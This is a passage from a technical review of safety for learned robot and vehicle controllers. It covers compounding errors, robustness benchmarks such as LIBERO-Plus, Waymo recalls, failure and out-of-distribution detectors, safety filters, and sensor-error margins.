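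The square appears because training measures ε on the driver's states, while the controller has to act in its own. Correction during training removes this mismatch. Engineers let the controller drive, ask the expert for the right action in each state it reaches, add those answers to the data and retrain, repeating the cycle several times. The standard algorithm of this kind is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. If the controller's error rate is ε in the states that it visits itself, the expected number of wrong steps is εT. Suppose also that the expert could make up for any single mistake at a cost of no more than u steps. The total loss is then at most

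uεT,

which grows in proportion to the run length. With u = 5, the 100-second run loses at most 0.5 steps on average, compared with about 50 before.

This result holds only if the network can learn the expert's corrections well enough to keep ε small in the states it reaches, and if mistakes can be repaired with a penalty that doesn't grow with the length of the run. If a robot pushes a glass off a table, no later action will put the glass back, so u can be as large as the remaining length of the run, and the error can again grow with the square of the run's length.

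Results from LIBERO, a set of 40 simulated tasks for a robot arm, are consistent with compounding errors. One of its four groups of ten tasks contains longer tasks. In tests by Lee and colleagues, π0.5 succeeded in 84.6% of trials on the long tasks, compared with 95% to 99% in the other three groups. Reducing the deviations caused by noise raised its success by 11.4 percentage points on the long tasks and by at most 4 points in any other group. Longer tasks also offer more chances to fail, though, so success would fall with length even if no mistake led to another. The recorded paths are more direct evidence of compounding, because they show that the uncorrected model often strayed far from the intended path, where its camera images no longer resembled the training data.

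A safety layer does not stop the vehicle from drifting into unfamiliar states, because it can move far from familiar ones without leaving the safe set. An override can even make the next state less familiar. If the layer stops the vehicle in the middle of an aisle where no recorded driver ever stopped, the controller has to continue from there. Training with the layer in place, as Oh and colleagues did, adds such states to the data.

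### Changing one thing at a time

LIBERO-Plus measures how controllers cope with unfamiliar conditions by changing seven aspects of the LIBERO tasks: the camera's viewpoint, the robot's initial position, the layout of the objects, the wording of the instruction, the background, the lighting and the amount of noise in the images. It has 10,030 test cases. The controllers below learned only the original tasks. The figures for GR00T N1.7 and π0.5 come from Lee and colleagues, and those for w²VLA from Tsagkas and colleagues. The table omits image noise, which is a sensor fault.

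| Change | GR00T N1.7 | π0.5 | w²VLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.5% | 93.8% | 88.6% |
| Camera viewpoint | 57.3% | 51.2% | 9.8% |
| Initial robot position | 61.8% | 70.0% | 59.9% |
| Object layout | 80.9% | 79.9% | 67.3% |
| Instruction wording | 82.3% | 72.5% | 88.6% |
| Background | 93.5% | 83.6% | 87.5% |
| Lighting | 94.5% | 85.8% | 87.0% |

The performance of all three models drops most when the camera moves. It drops much less when the lighting or background changes, even though new lighting can alter every pixel in the image. This is probably because lighting doesn't change where the arm has to move to reach a cup that appears in, say, the upper left of the image. A different viewpoint does change this, and a different starting position means that the arm needs a different movement to reach the same cup.

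The results for w²VLA support this explanation. Its success rate falls from 88.6% to 9.8% under camera changes but only to 87.0% under lighting changes. The simulator gave the model the exact location of each object in the image, so a failure to find objects can't explain the drop. Tsagkas and colleagues explain that the model had learned to convert a location in the image into an arm movement, and that this conversion holds only for the training camera's position. They suggest using three-dimensional coordinates relative to the robot, which would not change with the viewpoint. Because the simulator supplied the object locations, the w²VLA column can't be compared fairly with the other two.

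Models with similar averages across the axes can differ widely on individual ones. In Lee and colleagues' comparison, another model, X-VLA, scores 71.4% overall, almost the same as π0.5's 71.8%. X-VLA succeeds in only 23.4% of trials under camera changes, less than half π0.5's rate, but in 89.7% when the robot starts from a new position, well above π0.5's rate. A company would have good reason to prefer π0.5 if it expects its cameras to get knocked, but not if its robots start from many positions.

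Results can also differ widely for the same model. Tsagkas and colleagues quote a camera score of 72.0% for π0.5 from other researchers, about 21 points above the figure in the table. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a third test, in which π0.5 fell from 91.1% to 16.8%. In that test, the researchers blanked out the camera on the robot's wrist, which moves with the arm and keeps the same view of the gripper when somebody shifts the outside camera. Their result shows how much a controller with a single outside camera depends on that camera's position, so it cannot be compared directly with the other two. The model's name alone is therefore not enough to predict a LIBERO-Plus score, which also depends on how the controller was trained and which sensors it uses.

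### Moving the camera on a real robot

Huang and colleagues also tested camera changes on a real robot arm with three tasks: putting a battery in a box, closing a laptop lid and taking headphones off a stand. They recorded 70 demonstrations of each task with three cameras running at once, then trained two versions of π0.5 on the recordings, one with standard training and one with an extra penalty for producing different movements for two views of the same moment. In use, each version received one external camera image at a time. They tested both versions with the camera in the three training positions and in three new ones, with ten trials for each task and position.

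| Camera positions | Standard training | With the extra penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Seen in training, all tasks | 80 of 90 | 79 of 90 |
| New, all tasks | 48 of 90 | 67 of 90 |
| New, laptop lid | 26 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| New, battery | 17 of 30 | 23 of 30 |
| New, headphones | 5 of 30 | 14 of 30 |

With standard training, moving the camera cut the success rate from 89% to 53%, although the robot, objects and tasks stayed the same. The size of the drop depended on how far the new view was from the old ones. The standard version succeeded in 20 of 30 trials with a more distant camera, 17 of 30 with one rotated around the table, and 11 of 30 with one placed higher and pointed down more steeply. With the camera in that last position, it never got the headphones off the stand in ten attempts, while the other version did so four times.

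The difference between 48 and 67 successes is probably not due to chance, but ten trials are too few to say much about any single task and position. The penalty also can't supply information that is missing from the image. Most of the remaining headphone failures happened near contact, when the new view hid the thin headband and small errors in the angle of approach made the gripper miss.

When Huang and colleagues restricted the training views in simulation, the penalty helped at horizontal angles, distances and camera rotations outside the training range. But it made the controller worse when they trained with the camera raised by 8 degrees and tested at 15. Success at several unfamiliar viewpoints is therefore weak evidence about another one, even when the change seems modest.

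### Task failure and harm

LIBERO-Plus and most similar benchmarks count whether the robot finished its task, so a success rate of 9.8% does not mean that the robot did damage in the other 90.2% of trials. A trial counts as a failure whether the arm stops short of a cup or smashes it. A simulator that checks only whether the cup reached the shelf will also record a success even if the arm knocked over a lamp on the way.

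In trials on real robots, some failures were more dangerous than others. When Tsagkas and colleagues put extra objects on the table, w²VLA sometimes closed its gripper in mid-air, which is harmless. In ten tasks run by Lee and colleagues, π0.5 often pressed down into objects until the robot stopped, which could damage the object or the arm. Their correction for noise raised the success rate from 40% to 68% and eliminated the pressing failures. The robot still failed in about a third of trials, so the success rate alone would not have shown that the more dangerous failures had stopped.

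A test of a safety layer has to record contact forces, collisions or broken objects as well as finished tasks. If the layer stops an arm just before it crushes a cup, the task still fails, so a benchmark that counts only finished tasks gives the same score as if the cup had been crushed. If the layer also stops some movements that would have been fine, the score falls even though the robot is safer.

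### Closed lanes and flooded roads

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, issued recalls in 2026 over conditions that its cars mishandled. Its filings with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) describe how whole vehicles behaved, but not how much of the driving software is learned, whether its training included those conditions, or what safety layer, if any, checked its actions. They also give no crash rate.

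Waymo recalled all 3,871 of its vehicles that could drive on freeways without a driver. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), six cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix in April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars dealt with closures. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and entered lanes with active construction. Waymo says that in these 13 events the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards.

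A safety layer that checks only for collisions might not have prevented these events. If a closed lane is empty, the car has plenty of room to stop, so the layer would allow the action. To block it, the layer's system model would have to include the closure, which means recognising the same signs and cones that the driving software may have missed.

Waymo restricted freeway driving again after the May events. It started installing new software on June 16 and began to return to freeways on June 25. The restriction was a coarse safeguard. A car that stays off freeways cannot enter a closed freeway lane, whatever its software would have done there, so the company could impose the limit before it understood the cause. Safety engineers call this narrowing the *operating domain*, the stated conditions in which the system may run. The restriction also ruled out every driverless freeway trip, including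 the great majority that would never have encountered a closed lane.

The new software did not solve the problem. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight more closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6, and three on November 9. California's motor vehicle department barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, and the company then stopped freeway trips nationwide. The new recall covers 4,488 vehicles. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo knew of no collisions or injuries from these incidents and was still working on a remedy in late November. Even without a collision, a car travelling at speed through a work zone puts the workers there at risk.

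A recall that Waymo filed at the same time did involve a collision. One of its cars was following a police officer's directions at an intersection when something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. The car had followed the officer's hand signals correctly until then, so a test with an officer in plain view would not have exposed the fault.

The flooded-road recall shows that a car can detect an unusual condition and still respond badly to it. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes an empty Waymo car that came to a flooded section of a 40 mph road on April 20. The car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in. The flood swept it away, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 robotaxis*. That day, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to restrict all 3,791 affected vehicles at times and places with a higher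 risk of flooding on faster roads. This restriction is less certain than the freeway ban because Waymo has to predict where the water will be, whereas its maps already show where the freeways are.

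## Detecting unfamiliar states in time to act

The Waymo car detected the floodwater but still drove into it. An alarm helps only if it comes early enough to prevent harm and triggers a response that does so. An *out-of-distribution detector* raises an alarm when the current situation is unlike the training data, whereas a safety layer checks where the proposed action would lead. Many recent designs are *failure detectors*, which estimate whether the robot is failing at its task, whatever the cause.

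### Three measures of unfamiliarity

*Can you trust your Agent?* (Haider, Roscher and colleagues, 2024) compared three types of detector. Each gives the current situation a score that should be higher when the situation is less familiar.

The simplest type stores states from familiar runs and measures the distance from the current state s to the nearest stored state s_i:

score = min over i of ‖s − s_i‖.

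If the stored speeds range from 0 to 4 m/s, a vehicle travelling at 6 m/s scores at least 2. Engineers have to choose the scale of each variable, because otherwise a metre of position counts as much as a metre per second of speed. This detector also ignores the order of events, so a vehicle that jerks back and forth between two ordinary speeds gets a low score.

A sequence detector would give that vehicle a high score. It uses a network with a memory of earlier steps, trained on familiar runs to predict the next few states. The detector then measures how far the actual states are from the prediction. This delays the score, since a prediction ten steps ahead can't be fully scored until ten steps later.

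The third type learns a dynamics model f̂, which predicts the next state from the current state and action. Its score is the prediction error:

score = ‖f̂(s_t, a_t) − s_{t+1}‖.

Suppose a vehicle moving at 4 m/s brakes at 2 m/s² on a dry floor. The model predicts a speed of 3.8 m/s after a tenth of a second. If a wet floor halves the braking, the actual speed is 3.9 m/s, so the prediction is off by 0.1 m/s. The nearest-state detector would miss this because 3.9 m/s is an ordinary speed. But the dynamics detector can't detect the wet floor until the vehicle brakes.

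### Setting the threshold from familiar data

The detector raises an alarm when its score passes a threshold. Engineers can't collect examples of conditions nobody has thought of, so they often set the threshold using familiar data alone. Haider and colleagues scored a fresh set of familiar runs and set the threshold at the 99th percentile, so that 1% of familiar steps would trigger an alarm.

A controller that takes 20 steps a second takes 1,200 steps a minute, so this threshold produces 12 false alarms a minute. High scores often come in bursts, so there would be fewer separate interruptions, but still far too many for a working vehicle. To get one false alarm per eight-hour shift, engineers would have to set the false-alarm rate at 1 in 576,000 steps. Reliably estimating the threshold for that rate would take much more than eight hours of familiar driving.

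One remedy is to add up the scores over a short window, so that a single odd step doesn't trigger an alarm. Another is to set the alarm threshold to limit the chance of a false alarm over a whole run. Suppose engineers record 19 successful runs and use the highest score in any of them as the threshold. If the next successful run comes from the same conditions, each of the 20 runs is equally likely to contain the highest score, so the chance of a false alarm in the new run is at most 1 in 20.

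This is a simple case of *conformal prediction*. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) used conformal methods with 50 successful runs per simulated task and 10 per real one. With 10 runs, the lowest false-alarm rate the simple method can guarantee is 1 in 11, or about 9%.

The guarantee applies only to successful runs in familiar conditions and doesn't cover the share of failures the detector will catch. False-alarm rates can also rise when conditions change. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) chose thresholds that gave about 5% false alarms on one set of simulated runs, then measured the rate on others. A monitor that checked whether the robot's hand was still moving raised false alarms in about 7% of successful runs. Another, which used the controller's internal values, raised them in 26.5%.

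### The Fraunhofer study

Haider and colleagues tested whether detectors could warn of harm in time to prevent it. They used reinforcement learning to train a simulated robot arm to pick up a box and move it to a target. The controller received 25 numbers describing the box, the gripper and the target, but no camera images. It succeeded in 99 of 100 runs under familiar conditions. None of those runs had a critical event, which they defined as the box falling to the floor, or onto the table from more than 10 cm.

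They then changed one condition at a time without retraining the controller and recorded 100 runs in each altered setting. They replayed each run that had a critical event, freezing the arm one step earlier each time, until the event no longer happened. This gave the last moment at which stopping would have prevented the event.

| Setting | Tasks completed | Runs with a critical event | Preventable by freezing the arm | Average warning needed |
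|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 99 | 0 | – | – |
| Box twice as large in each dimension | 14 | 52 | 51 | 12.6 steps |
| Box 20 times as heavy | 82 | 30 | 30 | 18.9 steps |
| Sphere instead of a box | 56 | 36 | 32 | 16.3 steps |
| Box near the table's edge | 89 | 12 | 11 | 9.9 steps |
| Moving box | 44 | 68 | 27 | 20.2 steps |

With the heavy box, the controller completed 82 tasks but had critical events in 30 runs, so it dropped the box and still finished in at least 12 runs. The moving box slid at 0.25 m/s whatever the arm did, which is probably why freezing the arm so often failed to help. Freezing the arm could not have prevented 41 of those 68 events, even with a perfect detector.

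The researchers evaluated the detectors with AUROC, the standard machine-learning measure. It is the probability that a randomly chosen step from an altered setting scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar step. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. They also tested the detectors at the fixed threshold, counting an alarm as true only if it came early enough that freezing the arm would prevent a critical event. An alarm in a run with no such event to prevent counted as false.

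| Detector | Average AUROC | True alarms, in time | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to nearest states | 0.90 | 52% | 85% |
| Sequence prediction | 0.89 | 55% | 84% |
| Dynamics model | 0.90 | 65% | 81% |

The gap arises because AUROC measures whether the detector can identify a changed setting, and most runs in changed settings did no harm. With the large box, the dynamics detector gave a timely alarm for 98% of the critical events, but its false-alarm rate was also 98%, so its alarms gave almost no information about whether the box would fall.

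The best detector depended on what had changed. For boxes near the table's edge, the nearest-state detector caught 92% of the events in time, because the position was unusual. For the heavy box, it caught only 10%, while the dynamics detector caught 43%. Weight was not among the 25 numbers, so it showed only in how the box moved once the arm touched it.

The alarms counted as false came in situations that were in fact unfamiliar, so a factory operator who wants the robot to stop whenever the parts change would not call them false. The study also covers only one simulated task and one crude fallback. Still, it shows that a detector with an AUROC of 0.90 can miss almost half of the preventable events.

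### Newer detectors for robot controllers

Many newer detectors work with camera images and use the controller's own internal values. Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, updated the distance method for vision-language-action models. They take the values z in the network's last layer before the output and compute

d² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ),

where μ is the average of those values over the training data and Σ describes how they vary together. The formula measures each deviation relative to the normal variation. A value that usually varies by 0.1 and is now off by 0.5 counts as much as one that usually varies by 1 and is off by 5.

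A second score measures whether the controller keeps changing its plan. The controller plans a short sequence of movements, carries out the first part and then plans again, so consecutive plans overlap. Large, persistent differences between the overlapping parts suggest trouble. The detector raises an alarm if either score is high. It needs no examples of failure and adds only 1 to 3 milliseconds to each round of planning.

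Seligmann and colleagues tested the detector on six real tasks with two controllers. Their measure combined the share of alarms that were correct with the share of failures caught, with 1 as a perfect score. The detector scored 0.86 to 1.00 with X-VLA but 0.63 to 0.96 with π0.5, so a good result with one controller doesn't carry over to another. It can miss a robot that confidently stops or ignores its instruction, because the internal values and the plans may both look normal. The researchers say safety around people cannot depend on this detector alone.

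To reduce false alarms, Römer and colleagues require both unfamiliar observations and uncertain actions before flagging a problem. To measure unfamiliarity, they train one network to copy the outputs of another, randomly initialised network on familiar observations. The copy is usually poor on unfamiliar ones. To measure uncertainty, they sample many plans for the same observation and check how scattered they are. Plans can split between passing an obstacle on the left and on the right without counting as uncertain, as long as the plans within each group are similar.

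The experiments tested two rules, "both scores high" and "either score high", on three simulated and two real tasks. They also compared a separate threshold for each time step with a single threshold for the whole run.

| Alarm when | Threshold | Failures caught | False alarms | Average alarm time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both scores are high | each step | 91% | 35% | 30% into the run |
| Both scores are high | whole run | 59% | 13% | 45% into the run |
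| Either score is high | each step | 100% | 95% | 2% into the run |
| Either score is high | whole run | 93% | 57% | 20% into the run |

False alarms are measured as a share of successful runs, and alarm time as a share of the maximum run length. The third rule caught every failure, but only by stopping almost every run as soon as it started. The first rule caught most failures fairly early, but it would have interrupted about a third of the runs that went on to succeed. The conformal guarantee doesn't apply to the first rule's threshold, and the successful runs included some in altered settings that the controller could handle.

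A robot can also fail by steadily repeating a useless movement. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes Sentinel, which uses one detector for erratic actions and a vision-language model to check for stalled progress. According to the paper, raising an alarm when either one detects a problem may increase false alarms.

Other recent detectors learn from failed runs as well as successful ones. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) breaks the controller's internal values into features that correspond to events such as "gripper near the bowl" or "about to close the gripper". A monitor then learns how these features behave in failing runs. In simulation with π0.5, it caught 99% of failures with false alarms in 3% of successful runs, but the median alarm came 10 steps after the failure began.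 An alarm at that point can stop a robot from wasting time but may come too late to stop it from dropping a glass.

On a real robot, their best monitor for a task with a pot, a lid and a stove caught 8 of 11 failures with one false alarm. The median alarm came two seconds before the human operator stopped the arm. In a cup-stacking task, it caught every failure on the second cup and none on the first. These figures are uncertain because the researchers had few real attempts to learn from and the operator ended failing ones quickly.

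Long tasks are harder to monitor. In *Foresight*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on the predictions of a *world model*, a learned model of how the scene will change after an action. Its score, the average of the share of failures it caught and the share of successes it did not flag, was 0.94 for tasks of about 250 steps, 0.80 for about 1,500 steps and 0.78 for about 8,600 steps. The tasks and controllers also differed, so length is not the only possible cause. On real robots, a version that judged each moment separately did little better than chance, while versions that used the whole sequence so far did much better.

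### Whether the alarm comes in time

A detector can score well just by measuring how long a run has lasted. In Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues' simulated tests, every failed run continued until the time limit, so a score based only on elapsed time separated failures from successes perfectly, although it would be useless as an early warning. When the researchers restricted the movement monitor's scores to the early part of each run, its AUROC fell from 0.979 to 0.637.

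A better test finds the last moment at which an intervention works and checks whether the alarm comes before it. Shangguan, Chitale and colleagues (2026), in *PREFAIL*, did this for a robot arm that carries an object on a flat tray at full speed. In simulation and on the real robot, they replayed each failed run with an emergency stop at different times, using binary search to find the last stop that kept the object on the tray.

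Their detector learns from these labelled runs and tracks how the object moves relative to the tray. On real runs, it caught 98.5% of failures, and 94% of its alarms were correct, with late alarms counted as incorrect. The unfamiliarity detectors tested for comparison flagged nearly every run, including all the successful ones. However, the new detector works so well partly because it has learned only one type of accident, with a single object on a tray. These results don't show that it would recognise any other type.

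The right moment to act also depends on the response available. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues saved the simulator's state throughout each run and restarted from those points. Of 66 failures by one controller, only 14 had any point from which continuing had a good chance of success. If the robot could also use a fixed recovery routine of pausing, releasing the object and backing away, the number rose to 34. The last such point came at a median of step 64 out of 220, while the movement monitor raised its alarms on failed runs at step 133 on average.

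They also calculated how many false alarms are affordable if an alarm makes the robot reset and start again. Let a reset cost 1 unit and a typical successful run cost 0.1. A failed run lasts more than twice as long and costs 0.227, so this is the most that an early alarm can save. A false alarm costs about 1.3 units, for the reset and the work of completing the task afresh. The controller failed in 13.7% of runs, so the break-even false-alarm rate f for a perfect detector satisfies

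13.7 × 0.227 = 86.3 × 1.3 × f,

which gives f of about 2.8%. The movement monitor missed some failures and caught others late, so it could afford only 1.0%. Its actual rate was 7.25%. With the two strongest controllers, no monitor clearly beat the policy of never intervening. With a weakened controller that failed in about a third of runs, one monitor did.

This calculation counts only lost time, which is a poor measure of safety. If each failure also caused damage equivalent to one reset, the break-even rate for a perfect detector would rise to about 13% under the same formula. With damage equivalent to ten resets, it would be about 56%. A detector that would be a nuisance on a robot whose failures only waste time can therefore be justified on one that might hurt someone.

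### Combining detection with action checking

An unfamiliarity detector and a safety layer that checks actions catch different problems. If the controller makes a dangerous mistake in a familiar aisle, the detector has nothing unfamiliar to flag, but the safety layer can still stop the action. A collision check would let a car enter an empty lane closed off with cones, while a detector might flag the unusual scene. Both can miss a wet floor that looks dry if the safety layer still uses the braking figure for a dry floor.

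The system also needs a way to respond when the detector raises an alarm. The simplest response is to switch to the fallback controller, but every false alarm then interrupts the work. A milder response makes false alarms less disruptive. Shangguan and colleagues' robot slows down as its predicted risk rises. In one example, the object would have fallen partway through a planned 1.2-second movement. By slowing down only when the risk rose, the robot finished safely in 1.3 seconds, whereas moving slowly from the start would have taken at least 1.8 seconds.

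Predictions can also help choose between permitted actions. In Zhong and colleagues' system, adding learned estimates of progress and risk to the fixed safety check raised task success by 7 percentage points across 600 simulated runs.

A closer combination accounts for unfamiliarity when defining the safe set. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) does this for safety filters that rely on a learned world model. In one of the paper's examples, the model predicted that a car driving into an unfamiliar obstacle would jump to a safe place. The filter uses several networks to predict the result of each action and treats strong disagreement between them as a failure, just like a collision. It then keeps the robot out of states from which either kind of failure would be unavoidable, so it can act before the robot reaches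 the unfamiliar region.

Networks trained on the same data can agree and still be wrong. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) showed this by simulating a car on a slippery patch, where it travelled 1.5 times as fast as in training. The networks' disagreement stayed low, and the car hit an obstacle. Cao and Bansal's own filter compares each prediction with the sensor readings that follow. When recent errors are larger, the filter uses a wider range of possible next states. It rates each action by the worst state in that range.

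In the warehouse example, a speed of 3.9 m/s instead of the predicted 3.8 would make the layer lower its braking estimate. Lowering it from 2 to 1 m/s² would double the calculated stopping distance at 4 m/s from 4 m to 8 m. A false alarm would make the vehicle keep a larger gap, but not necessarily stop.

In Cao and Bansal's test, this filter intervened early enough to steer the car away from the obstacle. It starts each run with its widest range because it has no errors to learn from yet. After that, it becomes more cautious only after a prediction fails, so the car had to be on the slippery patch before the filter could respond. If the patch had begun right in front of the obstacle, the error might have come too late for the filter to steer the car away.

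## Noisy, corrupted and missing sensor readings

Cao and Bansal's filter treats each sensor reading as correct, but readings can be wrong. One bad reading can cause errors in the learned controller, the safety layer or both.

### Noise, bias, dropout and misreading

Suppose the true distance to a wall is x and a laser scanner reports

y = x + b + n,

where b is a constant bias and n is random noise that changes with every reading. Averaging N independent readings divides the typical noise by √N, so 25 readings reduce a typical error of 0.2 m to 0.04 m. It has no effect on the bias. If the scanner sits half a metre behind the front bumper and the software assumes that it sits on the bumper, every gap comes out 0.5 m too long. Averaging also takes time. At ten readings a second, the vehicle travelling at 4 m/s covers about 10 m while it collects 25 of them, so the software has to combine old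 readings with a model of the vehicle's motion.

In a dropout, the sensor sends nothing and the software has to supply a value. If it repeats the last distance while the vehicle keeps moving at 4 m/s, the error grows by 0.4 m every tenth of a second. If it fills in a zero, the vehicle appears to be touching the wall.

A misreading occurs when a sensor precisely measures the wrong thing. A laser scanner's beam can reflect off rain, or pass through a glass door so that the scanner measures the distance to the wall behind it. The error can be many metres and last as long as its cause. Engineers can estimate noise and bias by pointing the scanner at a target a known distance away, but this test will not reveal misreadings caused by obstacles such as a glass door.

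### Seven models with faulty inputs

In *LIBERO-MOR*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested seven vision-language-action models on the 40 simulated LIBERO tasks. They applied 22 disturbances, one at a time, at three strengths each. Thirteen of the disturbances affect the camera images or the arm's measurements of its own position, and the others affect the instruction, the commands or the scene. The test included 93,800 runs, 200 of them undisturbed for each model. The models succeeded in 79% to 97% of undisturbed runs and in 40% to 63% of disturbed ones.

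The table shows how much of its undisturbed success rate the average model kept under four of the disturbances.

| Disturbance | Strengths tested | Success kept, average | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the image covered | 10%, 20% or 40% of the image | 33% | 23–44% |
| Noise in the hand's measured position | typically 1, 3 or 5 cm, plus rotation | 39% | 29–51% |
| Motion blur | 5, 9 or 15 pixels | 46% | 2–69% |
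| Commands delayed | 1, 3 or 5 steps | 48% | 42–59% |

Covering part of the image was the most harmful disturbance on average, probably because it can hide the object the arm has to reach. Delayed commands hurt every model about equally, whereas blur almost disabled UniVLA and did much less harm to others.

The models differed more when joint data was missing. At the mildest setting, the software dropped one reading in ten and repeated the previous value, and TBD-VLA succeeded in 68% of runs. At the strongest setting, the model received zeros in place of all measurements of the arm's own position. TBD-VLA succeeded in 0.5% of those runs, AVA-VLA in 5% and OpenVLA-OFT in 6.5%. The other four did about as well as at the mildest setting, and π0.5 succeeded in 70.5% of runs. The zeros may have caused some of the failures, because a model can mistake them for a real arm position.

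A model may also be unaffected because it never used the data. In *Outcome-Conditioned End-Effector Geometry Across Vision-Language-Action Policies* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026), UniVLA received a single outside camera image and no joint data. If Chen and colleagues set it up the same way, it had no joint data to lose. But its success rate in their test fell from 47% to 11% as noise in the hand position increased. Either their version reads the hand position, or the noise affected the arm in some other way.

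The gap between undisturbed and disturbed runs is hard to interpret. Pixel noise of only 1% of the brightness range cut π0.5's success rate from 97% to 74%, but noise five times as strong cut it only to 70%. Mild changes in brightness, shadow and image compression each gave about 74%. The model succeeded in 93% of runs with five unrelated objects in the scene, but in only 75.5% with one. Chen and colleagues do not explain the large initial drop, and some other difference between the two sets of runs may have contributed to it. Comparing the mildest and strongest settings avoids this problem. Between those settings, π0.5's success rate fell by 4 points with pixel noise, 37.5 with noise in the hand position and 40.5 with covered images.

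Chen and colleagues chose the disturbance strengths themselves rather than sampling them from faults recorded on working robots. They also weighted all 22 disturbances equally, although a robot with a clean lens and a slow network would need different weights. The 40% to 63% range therefore doesn't predict how often a robot will fail in a factory. Real faults can also occur together. When Lin and colleagues combined brightness changes, pixel noise, image shifts and covered patches, the ranking of their four models changed.

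### Training the controller to tolerate bad readings

An engineer might argue that the controller should learn to cope with bad readings, and some models already handle image noise well. Tsagkas and colleagues found that sensor noise lowered w²VLA's success rate only from 88.6% to 88.1% on LIBERO-Plus, which changes one condition at a time. The drop was larger for π0.5, from 96.9% to 86.7%, according to figures they quote from other researchers. Two versions of a smaller model, OTTER, lost 7 and 17 points.

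The w²VLA result arose because the simulator supplied the object locations, which noise in the image could not corrupt. On a real robot, the model would have to find the object in the noisy image.

In *RobustVLA*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained π0, the predecessor of π0.5, directly for robustness. They corrupted its inputs during training but still required the model to produce the movement from the original demonstration. This makes sense as long as the corruption does not change what the robot should do. For example, the robot should grasp a cup the same way whether the image is grainy or clear.

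To choose the next corruption i, their method picks the one with the highest value of

r_i + α √(ln n / n_i).

Here r_i measures how much the corruption has recently increased the model's error, n is the number of training rounds so far, n_i is the number of those rounds that used this corruption, and α sets the weight of the second term. That term favours corruptions rarely used so far. The researchers also trained the model on slightly altered movements, choosing the alterations that increased its error most.

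They then tested 17 disturbances on the LIBERO tasks. The table also includes a version of π0 that they trained with randomly chosen input corruptions.

| Disturbance | Standard π0 | Random corruptions | RobustVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.0% | 94.8% | 95.5% |
| Pixel noise | 51.4% | 64.1% | 93.8% |
| Dead pixels | 20.8% | 54.5% | 93.8% |
| Colour changes | 61.7% | 54.0% | 69.5% |
| Constant offset in movements | 23.0% | 27.6% | 42.3% |
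| Random noise in movements | 31.4% | 30.1% | 36.0% |
| External force on the arm | 37.1% | 31.9% | 40.8% |
| Average of all 17 | 62.6% | 61.8% | 76.6% |

RobustVLA greatly improved performance under pixel noise and dead pixels and barely lowered it in undisturbed runs. Random corruptions did not help on average, so the choice of corruption matters. On a real arm, with 25 demonstrations of picking up a bowl, standard π0 succeeded in 37.5% of disturbed trials and RobustVLA in 92.5%. Using 100 demonstrations raised standard π0 only to 65%, so more ordinary data did not close the gap.

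The gains are much smaller when something disturbs the arm's movement. A push can move the arm to a position that no demonstration covers, and restoring a clean image does not help it recover. Success under the external force, which was also absent from training, rose by less than 4 points, so robustness to one fault is weak evidence of robustness to another.

No training method can teach a controller to distinguish between situations that produce identical sensor readings. Suppose a scanner reports 6 m both when a wall is 6 m away and when a glass door is 3 m away with a wall behind it. If the earlier readings are also the same, the controller receives the same input in both cases and has to respond in the same way. The only safe response is to drive as if the glass door were always there, unless the vehicle has another sensor that can detect glass.

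Robust training is still worthwhile alongside a safety layer, because a controller that proposes sensible actions despite a grainy image needs fewer overrides. But its success rate comes from tests of selected faults, and even at 93.8%, the controller doesn't finish about one run in sixteen.

### Error margins in the safety layer

The safety layer needs its own protection, because its calculation is only as good as the readings it uses. For the vehicle travelling at 4 m/s with brakes that slow it by 2 m/s², the stopping distance is 4 m if the readings are exact. Suppose instead that the gap reading can be wrong by up to e_g = 0.5 m and the speed reading by up to e_v = 0.4 m/s. The layer has to assume the shortest gap and the highest speed that these readings allow:

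measured gap − e_g ≥ (measured speed + e_v)²/(2a).

A measured speed of 4 m/s could mean a true speed of 4.4 m/s, at which stopping takes 4.84 m. The measured gap must therefore be at least 4.84 + 0.5 = 5.34 m, about a third more than before.

The speed error adds 0.84 m to the required gap, more than the gap error does, and its effect grows with speed. At 8 m/s, the speed error accounts for 1.64 m of the 2.14 m that the same two errors add. On a fast vehicle, a better speed sensor may therefore save more space than a better distance scanner.

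This calculation needs a firm limit on the error, but random noise may not have one. Suppose the noise in the gap reading follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.2 m. A reading will then be more than 0.5 m too long about 0.6% of the time. If the errors are independent, a vehicle with ten readings a second will get such a reading about once every 16 seconds. Widening the margin or combining several readings makes it rarer for the error to exceed the margin, but neither rules it out.

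The limit on sensor error must also include any bias. If engineers measure only how much the readings scatter around their average, they will miss the constant error from a scanner mounted half a metre behind the bumper. No practical margin covers a large misreading, such as when the scanner misses a glass door and detects the wall behind it. The door might be anywhere in front of the wall, so the vehicle could never move if the margin had to cover every possible position.

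### Tracking every possible state

Earlier readings can rule out some of the states that a single reading leaves open. The shield in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* keeps a list B of all states consistent with the history so far. After the system takes action a and receives reading z, the new list is

B′ = {s′ : s′ can follow some state in B after action a, and s′ can produce reading z}.

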